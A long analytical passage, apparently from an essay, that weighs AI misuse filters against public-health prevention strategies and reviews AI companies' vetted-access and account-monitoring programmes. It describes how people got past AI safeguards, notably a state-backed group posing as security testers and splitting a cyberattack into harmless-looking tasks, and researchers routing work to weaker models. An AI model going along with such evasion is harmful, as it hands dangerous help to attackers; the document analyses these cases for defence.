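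Some companies release AI models with weaker filters, and no pandemic has followed. This is weak evidence against safeguards, although people who doubt them will be tempted to cite it. If those models are less capable, they would pose less danger even with the same filters. A rare catastrophe would also probably not have happened yet under any policy.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often successful precautions make people complacent, because writers on the subject tend to choose cases where they did. Polio vaccination is a clear exception. Nobody has caught wild polio inside the United States since 1979, yet in the 2010s more than nine in ten American toddlers were still getting the vaccine. Systematic evidence from flood insurance is less encouraging. The economist Justin Gallagher found that purchases in American communities jump in the year after a flood and then gradually return to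 their earlier level. Insurance doesn't prevent floods, so this shows the effect of years without a flood rather than of a successful precaution, but successful precautions also lead to years without harm.

The difference may come partly from how often people have to choose. Homeowners renew their flood insurance every year, whereas American schools require polio vaccination, so parents who have never seen the disease don't have to be persuaded again. A chatbot filter is closer to the school rule because users can't switch it off. If support for it fades, the result is more likely to be complaints, lost customers and pressure on the company.

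Research on near misses suggests that companies should also be careful how they describe their successes. Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people become less cautious after a near miss that looks like a disaster avoided, and more cautious after one that looks like a disaster that almost happened. A company can describe a blocked request for help with a pathogen either way.

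### What Anthropic's blocked requests prove

AI companies have some evidence that outsiders lack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. As far as the company knew, no private firm had published evidence of this kind before. The safeguards did more in some cases than in others.

| Research | What the safeguards did | What Claude still provided |
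|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked requests for help with a grant application | Later, editing help with the research write-ups |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off the stronger models | Mostly clerical help, from weak models |
| Immune evasion in the virus family that includes smallpox | Did not block the work | A complete grant application, in about an hour |
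| Designing molecules from animal venoms, with painkilling and paralysing targets | Mostly let the work through | Help with a toxin atlas and a design tool |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mostly let the work through | Help with the research and its progress reports |

The chikungunya case is the clearest example of a block. In May 2026 a classifier stopped requests about a grant application that presented the work as civilian, although a military institute was to carry it out. The block proves that somebody wanted the help and that the classifier detected the request, but not that it prevented an attack or even delayed the research. The research continued after Anthropic banned the accounts. The operator of the service the researchers used was back within days, and the service later sent sensitive requests to other companies' models.

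A blocked request also doesn't prove malice when the research is dual-use. Anthropic calls the people involved working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. But scientists who mean no harm can still contribute to a weapons programme. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat believed that their work was basic or defensive. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before its release, went further than Anthropic. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes him calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. The published evidence supports concern about the research, but it doesn't establish that any of these scientists was developing a weapon.

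The bird flu case is better evidence that a safeguard made a difference. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because the classifiers on stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic estimated that the researcher got much less help than a stronger model would have given. Anthropic was judging its own product, but its estimate at least compares what happened with what would have happened without the safeguard. An outsider could test the estimate by giving the weaker and stronger models the same harmless stand-in tasks.

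The last three cases are examples of what the classifiers miss. Anthropic designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons capable of catastrophe, but the venom and toxin projects concerned new compounds with possible medical uses. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such work and that the company needs to know more about who its users are.

None of the five cases involved Claude Fable 5, whose much broader filter had annoyed many biologists. They illustrate why Anthropic widened the filter, but they are not evidence that the wider filter prevented anything. Anthropic also chose them as the most notable examples, so they don't show how common such work is. A separate search gives a better idea. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian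 science, so most of the work was probably harmless even in a group chosen for suspicion.

Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, along with details of the biological agents and techniques. It explained that naming the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. Technical details could also help someone repeat the work, and a precise account of what a classifier caught would show the next person what to avoid. But without these details, readers can't check whether the research was as dangerous as the company believes, and the company has an interest in making its safeguards look necessary. Letting independent experts see the confidential details would help, provided they can publish their disagreements.

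Companies could also publish how many harmless requests their classifiers block. Anthropic's cases don't include this number for the months they cover, so nobody can use them to work out how many false alarms there were per dangerous request caught. Researchers could also run controlled trials in which volunteers attempt a harmless task that needs similar skills to a dangerous one, half with a filtered model and half with an unfiltered one. Comparing how far each group gets would show how much help the filter removes, though not how many people would have misused that help.

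Evidence that a safeguard works is easiest to collect when the harm is common enough to count. Anthropic, for example, described a network of deceptive dating apps whose AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A company that shuts down such a network can count the conversations before and after, and check whether they reappear elsewhere. Such evidence is hardest to collect for the catastrophes that are meant to justify the broadest filters.

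### Whether evidence of success raises support

Even good evidence may not change many minds. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies* (Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues, 2020) combined randomised experiments in which some people received evidence about a policy, usually one on health or the environment, and others did not.

| What people heard | Experiments | Participants | Standardised effect | Support, starting from 50% |
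|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy works | 35 | 30,858 | 0.11 | Rises to 54% (plausible range 53–56%) |
| The policy fails or does harm | 10 | 5,078 | −0.14 | Falls to 44% (plausible range 41–47%) |

The standardised effect measures the change against the normal spread of opinion, and both figures are small. Reynolds and colleagues had expected bad news to influence people more than good news, but the two effects were similar. They rated 26 of the 35 effectiveness experiments at high risk of bias, mostly because nobody had tested whether the questions about support were valid and reliable. The other nine gave an effect of 0.12, almost the same as the full set. The evidence on bad news is weaker, since only three of the ten studies were not rated high-risk, and their combined effect of −0.08 could be due to chance.

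Two other experiments also point to a modest effect. In *Public support for policies to improve population and planetary health*, evidence of effectiveness accounted for about 1% of the variation in support, compared with 4% for the behaviour the policy targeted. *Public acceptability of nudging and taxing to reduce consumption* found that people's beliefs about whether a policy works depended more on the policy and the behaviour than on the evidence they had read.

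Four percentage points could still decide a close vote, and Reynolds and colleagues compare the figure with the 3.8-point margin in the 2016 Brexit referendum. But participants in these experiments usually saw one message and no counterargument. AI users will also hear from people whose work the filter has blocked, and hear about researchers who bypassed it.

The policies had another advantage over a weapons filter because their supporters could name a specific result. One message in the experiments was that a tax would reduce obesity by 1.6%. No AI company can yet give such a figure for how much its filter helps prevent a pandemic. It could report how the filter performs in controlled trials and acknowledge what remains uncertain. Reynolds and colleagues found no sign that admitting uncertainty weakened a message, although they had too few studies to rule out such an effect.

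## When public health targets everyone and when it targets the few

Public health researchers have been able to check whether Rose was right to prefer population strategies because they can count heart attacks, whereas AI companies can't count the pandemics their filters prevent. The answer varies by disease, depending mainly on how concentrated the risk is, how well doctors can predict who will fall ill, how much the measure burdens each person, and whether health services can reach the people at greatest risk.

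A short formula connects several of these. Suppose that a share *q* of all future cases will come from the high-risk group, that a share *a* of the group takes up a treatment, and that the treatment cuts the risk of those who take it by a fraction *r*. If the people who take it are typical of the group, targeting prevents *q* × *a* × *r* of all cases. A population measure that cuts everyone's risk by a fraction *R* prevents *R* of them. Targeting therefore prevents more cases when:

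*q* × *a* × *r* > *R*

For example, if the group accounts for 30% of cases, and half its members take a treatment that halves their risk, targeting prevents 7.5% of cases. A population measure would match that by cutting everyone's risk by 7.5%. If the group accounts for 80% of cases, the population measure would have to cut everyone's risk by 20%, which is much harder. The formula leaves out the burden of each approach, which is usually smaller with targeting because fewer people are affected.

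### When prediction is weak

For dementia, *q* is small. *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high‐risk screening* (Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used a study that began recruiting people aged 40 to 79 in Norfolk, England, in 1993 and followed them through health records for up to 29 years. Of 30,387 people, 3,801 developed dementia at least five years after joining. The researchers checked how many of these 3,801 people several published methods of predicting dementia would have picked out at the start. The table shows the results with each score's cut-off set to select roughly the top fifth, except for the gene test, which selects everyone who carries the variant.

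| Method | What it uses | Share of people classed as high-risk | Share of later cases among them | Cases per 1,000 high-risk people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIDE 1 | Age, sex, education, blood pressure, weight, cholesterol, exercise | 16% | 24% | 183 |
| CAIDE 2 | The same, plus a gene variant (APOE ε4) | 15% | 27% | 227 |
| LIBRA | Habits and health conditions that people can change or treat | 19% | 24% | 159 |
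| ANU-ADRI | Age, sex, education, habits and health conditions | 20% | 32% | 202 |
| Gene variant alone, women | APOE ε4 | 29% | 44% | 213 |
| Gene variant alone, men | APOE ε4 | 28% | 44% | 172 |

A score that selected 20% of people at random would find 20% of the cases, and 125 of every 1,000 people it selected would develop dementia. ANU-ADRI, the best of the four scores at finding cases, found 32%, and the rest occurred in people it classed as normal. Eight in ten of the people it classed as high-risk did not develop dementia during the study. Even a treatment that halved the risk of everyone in the high-risk group would prevent only 16% of all cases.

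Doctors could catch more cases by lowering the threshold. One suggested cut-off for CAIDE 1 would have caught 86% of cases but classed 69% of the population as high-risk. A programme that treated that many people would have most of the costs of a population strategy and would still have to screen everyone.

Prediction could probably work a little better than it did in this study. Walsh and colleagues scored each person only once, whereas a real programme could repeat the test as people's health changed. They also had no data on social and mental activity, which some of the scores include. They tested only prediction, so their results are evidence against relying on screening but don't show that any particular population measure would prevent dementia.

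Suicide is also hard to predict. According to *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, the vast majority of people who died by suicide after a formal assessment by a clinician had received a low-risk rating. Some patients hide their intentions out of shame or fear of being a burden. Suicidal feelings can also subside before an assessment and return afterwards, and overstretched hospitals have an incentive to rate patients low-risk before sending them home. Machine learning predictions still miss 25% to 50% of suicides.

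The paper also reanalyses a Swedish study that followed 48,649 people for 21 to 31 years after they were admitted to hospital for a suicide attempt. About 84% of them had made a type of attempt that carried a relatively low risk of later suicide. Roughly one in ten of this group later died by suicide, and these deaths made up 74% of all the suicides in the study. The remaining 16% died by suicide at nearly twice the rate, but there were too few of them to account for most of the deaths.

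The paper therefore recommends offering the same programme of care to everyone who comes to hospital after a suicide attempt or in a suicidal crisis, whatever their risk rating. When a large Australian mental health service did this, repeat visits for suicide attempts fell by 35% among people on the programme, but staff struggled to complete every step as numbers grew. The programme is less universal than it sounds. The service stopped trying to rank patients by risk, but it still selected them by a simple, visible event, and people who come to hospital after a suicide attempt are already at much higher risk than the general public.

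### When risk is concentrated

Heart disease was Rose's main example, and researchers have challenged him most directly on it. Rose compared population measures with treating people who had high cholesterol. By the 2000s, doctors were instead estimating each patient's overall risk from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and existing disease. *Revisiting Rose* (Manuel, Lim and colleagues, 2006) used a survey of 6,760 Canadian adults to estimate how many heart disease deaths each approach could prevent among Canadians aged 20 to 74.

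| Strategy | Share of people treated | Deaths avoided over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lower everyone's cholesterol by 2% | Everyone | 5,160 |
| Give statins to people with high cholesterol | 11.1% | 15,500 |
| Give statins to people at high overall risk | 12.9% | 35,800 |

The two targeted groups were about the same size, but choosing people by overall risk prevented more than twice as many deaths. About two-thirds of the people it selected did not have high cholesterol, so Rose's method would have missed them. More than half of Canadians in this age range had less than a 0.1% chance of dying from heart disease in the next ten years. Together they accounted for only 0.5% of expected deaths, so lowering their cholesterol could prevent few deaths in that time. Much of this concentration is due to age, because a group that includes 20-year-olds will have many people at almost no immediate risk.

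The comparison assumes that every patient takes the statins, which doesn't happen. Manuel and colleagues calculated that if only 16% did, the overall-risk strategy would prevent no more deaths than the population strategy. The comparison also assumes that a population measure can lower cholesterol by only 2%, the fall observed over ten years in an earlier study of 21 countries. If the benefit grows in proportion to the fall in cholesterol, a population measure would have to lower cholesterol by about 14% to match perfect use of statins.

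*Evaluating the impact of population and high-risk strategies for the primary prevention* (2004), a study of middle-aged British men by Jonathan Emberson and colleagues, had found more support for Rose. It estimated that population-wide falls of 10% in cholesterol and blood pressure would do more good than giving statins to high-risk men. Manuel and colleagues thought 10% was optimistic. They also pointed out that the British study excluded people who already had heart disease, a group that accounted for 35% of the predicted deaths in Canada. These are the patients doctors can identify most easily.

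The New Zealand epidemiologist Rod Jackson, lead author of the *British Medical Journal* editorial published with the Canadian paper, later argued for concentrating on these patients. A 2008 summary of the debate by bpac, a New Zealand organisation that advises doctors on prescribing, reports his view that people who have had a heart attack or stroke are easy to find and usually motivated to change, yet most were not getting all the treatment they needed. He argued that population measures would have to lower everyone else's risk by about 20% to do as much good, a "huge challenge" because countries had already made the easiest changes. The other side replied, as Rose had earlier, that drugs leave the underlying disease in place.

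Manuel and colleagues deliberately did not say which strategy was best, partly because the strategies cost different amounts. Statins alone took about 1% of Canada's health spending, not counting doctors' visits and tests, while the entire public health sector got about 2%.

### How side effects change the choice

Zulman, Vijan and colleagues (2008) looked more closely at the burden on each person in *The relative merits of population based and targeted prevention strategies*. They used national survey data to simulate more than 100 million Americans aged 30 or over with no history of heart disease or stroke. Their model's low-intensity measure is a public health campaign with no side effects. LDL is the form of cholesterol that doctors most want to lower.

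| Strategy | Heart attacks, strokes and similar events prevented over five years |
|---|---|
| Low-intensity measure for everyone | 0.75 million |
| Treatment for the quarter with the highest LDL | 0.79 million |
| Treatment for the quarter at highest overall risk | 1.56 million |
| Moderate-intensity measure for everyone | 1.87 million |

The moderate measure for everyone prevented the most events, a fifth more than targeting by overall risk. But its number needed to treat was 62, compared with 19 for targeting, which implies that it treated about 116 million people instead of 30 million.

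Even rare side effects can make targeting better than treating everyone. Suppose treatment causes one harm, as serious as the events it prevents, for every 100 people who receive it over five years. Treating everyone would cause 1.16 million harms and prevent about 0.7 million events on net, while targeting would cause 0.3 million harms and prevent nearly 1.3 million events on net. The two strategies have the same net benefit when treatment harms about 1 person in 280. Zulman and colleagues likewise found that a small degree of harm greatly increased the advantage of targeting, and that less accurate risk predictions reduced it only modestly. They concluded that population strategies can be excellent if they have almost no adverse effects.

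This supports Rose's own worry about tiny harms more than it refutes him. It also shows that a prediction can be useful without being very accurate. A doctor doesn't have to know which patients will have heart attacks, as long as heart attacks are common enough in the selected group to justify the treatment's side effects.

*Strategies for Primary Prevention of Coronary Heart Disease Based on Risk Stratification* (2015), a modelling study, reached the opposite conclusion about statins. Giving high-dose statins to everyone was cheaper and more effective than any method of selecting patients, and prevented an estimated 6.1 million heart attacks in men and 1.2 million in women. When a drug is cheap, the tests to decide who should have it can cost more than the drug. But the model also predicted about a million cases of hepatitis, more than half a million of muscle disease and 230,000 new diagnoses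 of diabetes. More than 80% of the harm from statins among women, and about a third among men, fell on those at low risk of heart disease, who had the least to gain.

Chiolero, Paradis and Paccaud (2015), in *The pseudo-high-risk prevention strategy*, warn that targeted prevention can drift towards treating everyone. Because risk rises gradually, there is no natural point at which "high" risk begins, and both frustrated doctors and drug companies have reasons to lower the threshold. In 2003, American guidelines created a category called "pre-hypertension" that covered 40% of men and 23% of women, on top of the 27% who already had high blood pressure. Later advice made 49% of Americans aged 45 to 75 eligible for statins. Chiolero and colleagues argue that this combines the disadvantages of both strategies, because doctors still have to test and monitor each patient, many patients benefit only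 slightly, and the causes of the population's risk remain.

They make an exception for the *polypill*, a proposed pill that combines several heart drugs and would be given to everyone over 55. It would also reach many people, but it needs almost no testing, and taking it could become a normal habit.

A newer proposal is to select people by how much a measure would help them, since someone at high risk can still gain little from treatment. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes a reanalysis of an American trial that compared intensive and standard treatment of blood pressure. A machine-learning method estimated each participant's benefit from characteristics such as age and medical history. Among participants with a predicted benefit, intensive treatment lowered the risk of cardiovascular disease by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points among those with high blood pressure.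 The reanalysis used data from a finished trial, so doctors would need to test the method on new patients before relying on it.

Rich countries have used both strategies against heart disease, with roughly equal success. *The impact of clinical and population strategies on coronary heart disease mortality* (Ahmadi and Lanphear, 2022) combined 22 studies covering 500 million people and attributed 48% of the fall in deaths since 1970 to lower risk factors across the population and 42% to medical care. The population share ranged from 19% to 73% in individual studies, so the six-point difference is too small to show which strategy did more. Medical care here also includes treating people who are already ill, so it is broader than Rose's high-risk strategy.

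### Smaller packs of painkillers

Targeted treatments are easier to test than measures that cover everyone, because researchers can randomly assign patients to a drug but can rarely assign a country to a law. Chiolero and colleagues think this is one reason medicine has leaned towards treating individuals. A British law on painkillers shows how hard such measures can be to evaluate.

In September 1998, the United Kingdom limited packs of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) to 16 tablets in ordinary shops and 32 in pharmacies. The drug is safe at normal doses but can destroy the liver in an overdose. Patients who had survived overdoses often told interviewers that they had acted on impulse, with tablets already in the house. Smaller packs leave fewer tablets at home at such moments. Like a chatbot filter, the law slightly inconveniences everyone because nobody can tell at the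 till which buyers are in danger.

Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, evaluated the law with an interrupted time series. This method fits a trend to the figures from before a change, projects it forward, and compares the projection with what happened. They used quarterly deaths in England and Wales from 1993 to 2009 in which paracetamol was the only drug involved. They included suicides and deaths where the coroner could not establish intent.

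There were 17 fewer deaths per quarter than expected from the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 9 to 25. Over eleven and a quarter years, that is 765 fewer deaths, or a fall of 43%. Including accidental poisonings raised the total to 990. For these estimates, the researchers assumed that the earlier trend would have continued for more than a decade. When they more cautiously assumed no further rise in deaths, the fall was 35%.

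The evidence on liver damage was weaker. Registrations for a liver transplant because of paracetamol fell by 61%, but neither this fall nor the fall in actual transplants was statistically significant under the cautious method. Some later accounts wrongly give 61% as the fall in deaths or transplants.

Overdoses did not become less common after the law, at least in Oxford. The hospital there saw an average of 567 non-fatal cases a year before the law and 602 afterwards, according to *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013). The team's earlier work had found that people took fewer tablets. If the law worked, it did so by making overdoses less dangerous, which counting them would not show.

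### Objections to the painkiller evidence

The main objection is that deaths from other causes were falling as well. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, also found a sudden drop in paracetamol deaths after the law. But deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants had fallen in a similar way, so they concluded that the law might have coincided with a wider decline in fatal poisonings.

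Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied that these were poor comparisons. The same law had also limited packs of aspirin, so a fall in aspirin deaths could be further evidence that it worked. Doctors had meanwhile been switching patients to newer antidepressants that were less dangerous in an overdose. Failing to find a difference from other drugs also doesn't prove that the law had no effect. Gunnell, who later co-wrote the 2013 evaluation, was hardly neutral, but the point about aspirin is strong, and Morgan and colleagues had already acknowledged it. Their results also support the law more than their conclusion suggests, because paracetamol deaths dropped more abruptly than suicides that did not involve drugs.

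Hawton and colleagues partly answered the objection by adjusting for deaths from other drugs, which barely changed their estimate. Those deaths had fallen by 25%, but without a sudden drop in late 1998. The timing is still a problem, however. Manufacturers began changing their packs in January 1998, and when the researchers used that date instead, paracetamol deaths still fell but the sudden drop disappeared. Smaller packs may have reached people's homes gradually, or deaths may already have been declining for another reason.

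Results from elsewhere are mixed too. The same law applied in Scotland, but researchers there found no effect on deaths. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses* (2025) reports that Scottish hospitals admit about 5,800 people a year for paracetamol poisoning. Ireland set lower limits in 2001, of 12 tablets in shops and 24 in pharmacies. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* (2011) reports that overdoses appeared to become smaller over the next two years, based on calls to Ireland's poisons centre. But Gunnell and colleagues found that Irish overdoses were about the same size as English ones, and suspected that Irish shops followed the rules less strictly.

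Enforcement may have been weak in Britain as well. Buckley and Gunnell cite a London study in which 46% of overdose patients had bought tablets in ways that violated the spirit of the rules, although few of the 60 patients Gunnell's team later interviewed in Oxford reported this. Buckley and Gunnell thought the law had probably changed the pattern of poisoning, but called the changes "far more modest than hoped".

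*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (2025), an overview of earlier reviews, doesn't resolve the dispute. One review found that hospital admissions for self-poisoning fell by 11% to 31% in five of six studies, but the evidence on deaths was mixed. Later studies linked the limits to fewer deaths. The overview rated four of the five reviews on medicines as critically low in quality. Australia reduced its pack sizes in February 2025, but it is still too early for a full evaluation there, according to *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes* (2026).

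The British law looks worthwhile even on pessimistic assumptions. England and Wales had roughly 53 million people at the time. If the law averted 765 deaths, it saved about 68 people a year, or 1 in every 780,000. At $10 million a life, that is worth about $13 a year to each person, or 38 minutes of their time at $20 an hour. If paracetamol deaths would have fallen by 25% anyway, like deaths from other drugs, the law averted about 320 deaths. It would then break even at 16 minutes per person per year, and few people spend that long buying an extra packet of painkillers. The law would be a mistake only if almost all of the fall in deaths would have happened without it.

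A hidden harm could still change the answer. One concern was that people would switch to anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can cause stomach bleeding. Gunnell and colleagues found no rise in hospital admissions for such bleeding, but noted that wider use of stomach-protecting drugs could have masked a rise.

### Who gains from a measure for everyone

A measure that covers everyone may still help some people much more than others. *A conceptual framework for selecting appropriate populations for public health interventions* (2023) recounts a 2008 argument by the Canadian researchers Katherine Frohlich and Louise Potvin that population strategies leave the social causes of ill health, such as poverty and poor education, unchanged. Better-off people are often more able to use what these strategies provide, so the gap between rich and poor can grow even as average health improves.

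Suppose a disease kills 10 in 1,000 rich people and 20 in 1,000 poor people. A leaflet campaign about diet persuades more of the rich, and cuts deaths by 30% among the rich but only 10% among the poor. The death rates fall to 7 and 18 per 1,000. Both groups are healthier, but the gap has grown from 10 deaths per 1,000 to 11, and the poor now die at 2.6 times the rate of the rich instead of twice the rate.

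Frohlich and Potvin wanted to keep population strategies and add measures for *vulnerable populations*, groups whose shared social position exposes them to many risks at once. Rose's high-risk strategy selects individuals instead.

Lindsay McLaren, Lynn McIntyre and Sharon Kirkpatrick replied in 2010 that population strategies need not widen the gap. They distinguished measures that change people's surroundings from those that rely on individuals to change their own behaviour, as the leaflets in the example do. If the government instead made manufacturers put less salt in bread, everyone who ate bread would benefit without reading or deciding anything. A rule that cut deaths by 20% in both groups would leave rates of 8 and 16 deaths per 1,000. The poor would still die at twice the rate of the rich, but the gap would shrink from 10 to 8.

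*Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* (2010) argues instead that the high-risk strategy can widen inequalities. Better-off people are more likely to attend a screening appointment, get a prescription and keep taking the pills, so the gap can grow at every step. The paper favours laws that change the whole food supply or environment, such as Denmark's ban on industrial trans fats and Finland's halving of the salt in processed food.

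The two sides disagree less than it appears, because Frohlich and Potvin's criticism applies best to campaigns that depend on people making an effort, while the reply applies best to rules that require none. Such rules can still burden some people more than others. A limit on painkiller packs is a greater nuisance to someone with chronic pain who lives far from a shop than to someone who buys one packet a year.

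### Choosing between the strategies

The conditions that favour each strategy can conflict. Suicide is hard to predict, which favours covering everyone, but no health service could give the whole population intensive psychiatric care. Health services therefore use cheap measures for everyone, such as smaller packs of painkillers, and keep the expensive ones for people who come to hospital in a crisis.

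| Condition | Favours covering everyone | Favours targeting a few |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harm arises | Across the population, as with dementia | Mostly in a small group, as with deaths from heart disease in Canada |
| Prediction | Weak or soon out of date, as with suicide | Good enough to find a group with many of the cases |
| Cost to each person | Tiny, as with smaller packs of painkillers | Noticeable, as with a drug's side effects |
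| Cost of sorting people | High compared with the measure, as with cheap statins | Low, as when a past heart attack identifies the patient |
| Reaching the people at risk | They are unknown or avoid screening | They are already in contact with a service and willing to take part |
| Effort required | Little or none, as with less salt in bread | A lot, so that people need individual help |

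## Vetted access, account checks and outside defences for AI

Almost all the danger from AI-assisted weapons comes from very few people, so targeted safeguards would work well if an AI company could identify who would misuse its model. The high-risk group's share of future cases, *q*, would then be close to 100%, and the company could leave everyone else alone. But people planning an attack will lie about what they are doing, which makes screening for them harder than screening for high blood pressure, where wanting to pass the test doesn't change a patient's reading.

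### Screening people who hide

In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's AI agents to attack roughly 30 targets worldwide. Fortune (2026) reports that the company called it the first documented cyberattack carried out largely by AI. According to Anthropic, the hackers told Claude they worked for a genuine security company and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Anthropic noticed the activity, investigated for about ten days and banned the accounts, but the hackers had already broken into a few of the targets.

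Attackers also learn to get round a filter, so it can become less accurate over time in a way that a cholesterol test doesn't. The filter in the earlier example caught 95% of dangerous requests and raised 53 false alarms for each one it caught. If half the attackers find a way round it, it catches fewer than half of the dangerous requests. Harmless users have no reason to change what they type, so the number of false alarms stays the same and the ratio doubles to about 105. A company has to keep retesting its filter against people who are trying to beat it, because last year's error rates may be far too low.

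One remedy is to judge accounts over time instead of single requests. In the same example, the filter flagged only about 1 in 50,000 of an ordinary user's requests, so an account with several flags in a week is unusual, but it may still belong to a vaccine researcher. The filter blocked 80% of such researchers' requests and 95% of dangerous ones, so an attacker's request is only 1.19 times as likely to be flagged as a researcher's. Ten flagged requests in a row raise the odds of an attacker by a factor of about 5.6, assuming the flags are independent. If researchers outnumber attackers by 1,000 to 1, the odds after those ten flags are still about 180 to 1 that the account belongs to a researcher.

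Account monitoring works better against abuse that looks nothing like honest customers' activity. Anthropic says that distillation often involves thousands of fake accounts, which a vaccine researcher would have no reason to create. Monitoring can also catch slow projects before they are finished, which matters in biology because making a pathogen takes months of laboratory work.

Companies usually ban abusers they find through monitoring, but a ban only works if a new account is hard to get. Anthropic banned the operator whose service the chikungunya researchers used, and the operator was back within days. Identity checks make it harder to return, but requiring them of everyone would again burden all users. Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly kept the strictest checks for people who want looser safeguards.

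### Proving that you defend computers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and the checks get stricter as the permitted work gets more dangerous.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Most users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
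| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, though high demand has lengthened the wait |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid subscription and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team applicants must confirm that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered as a business for at least a year, have two testers with offensive security certificates, and show recent evidence of its work. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access.

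All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. A bug hunter working alone can now apply for a class of model that, in the spring, Anthropic offered only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that run or maintain important software. The model offered then was Claude Mythos Preview. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that Glasswing had only about 200 partners even after it expanded in June. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* puts the June expansion at about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

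Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block permitted work while it refines them. Except for independent bug hunting, approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a firm that wants to use Claude on a client's network has to apply again.

OpenAI opened its programme to individuals earlier, launching Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Approved users get fewer interruptions on dual-use work, and those in the highest tiers could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI still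 restricts some requests from verified defenders.

An identity check confirms a user's name but reveals little about their intentions. It can deter criminals who want to hide their identity from police, but a state agency can supply an employee with a real passport and a real company. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for a related programme, acknowledges that the checks will not prevent all misuse and says OpenAI combines them with other safeguards. Verified accounts are also worth stealing, which is probably why Anthropic makes Defense Access users replace their access keys at least every seven days and will stop allowing long-lived keys from 15 December.

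Neither company's programme rules give an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how many honest applicants the checks turn away or how many dishonest ones they let through.

### Stricter checks in biology

Individual scientists have a harder time getting access. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, but the program is only open to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. The first customers for GPT-Rosalind, the biology model OpenAI launched in April, included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). In September, OpenAI extended access to eligible organisations worldwide, according to its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*.

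OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out the current rules, which divide access into two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reading the literature and planning experiments, with an older model and closer monitoring. Research covers frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, for a limited set of organisations. University laboratories in the United States can apply through a special academic plan, while those elsewhere have to go through an institution with a business agreement.

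Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The program gives approved professionals access to Mythos with safeguards designed for research and drug development, and leaves the other filters on. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by August. That month it also offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, but said biologists and chemists who received them would still be limited to its weaker Opus models. In September, only a set of US organisations had Mythos 5.1. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2.

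A rough calculation shows why biology checks are stricter. Suppose a programme admits 9,000 honest researchers who were each losing $625 a year to false refusals, as in the earlier example, and one dangerous person whom the filter would have stopped. The programme saves the researchers about $5.6 million a year. If the worst the dangerous person could do is a $20 million ransomware attack, the programme is worthwhile as long as the chance of the attack is below about 28%. If the worst is a pandemic that kills a million people, the chance has to be below about 1 in 1.8 million. The research itself may be worth hundreds of times as much as the time saved, but the gap between the two cases would still be enormous.

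Checking institutions doesn't remove the danger from insiders. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before trial, and a later scientific review found the laboratory evidence less conclusive than the FBI had suggested. But if the FBI was right, he would have passed almost any check of employer and qualifications. Companies therefore have good reason to keep monitoring people after approving them.

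### Predicting who is a teenager

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026 to identify users to protect. The software estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the user's stated age, the age of the account and the times of day when it is active. If the user seems to be a minor, ChatGPT limits sexual and violent roleplay, depictions of self-harm and some other material. An adult mistaken for a teenager can restore full access by verifying their age, for example with a selfie.

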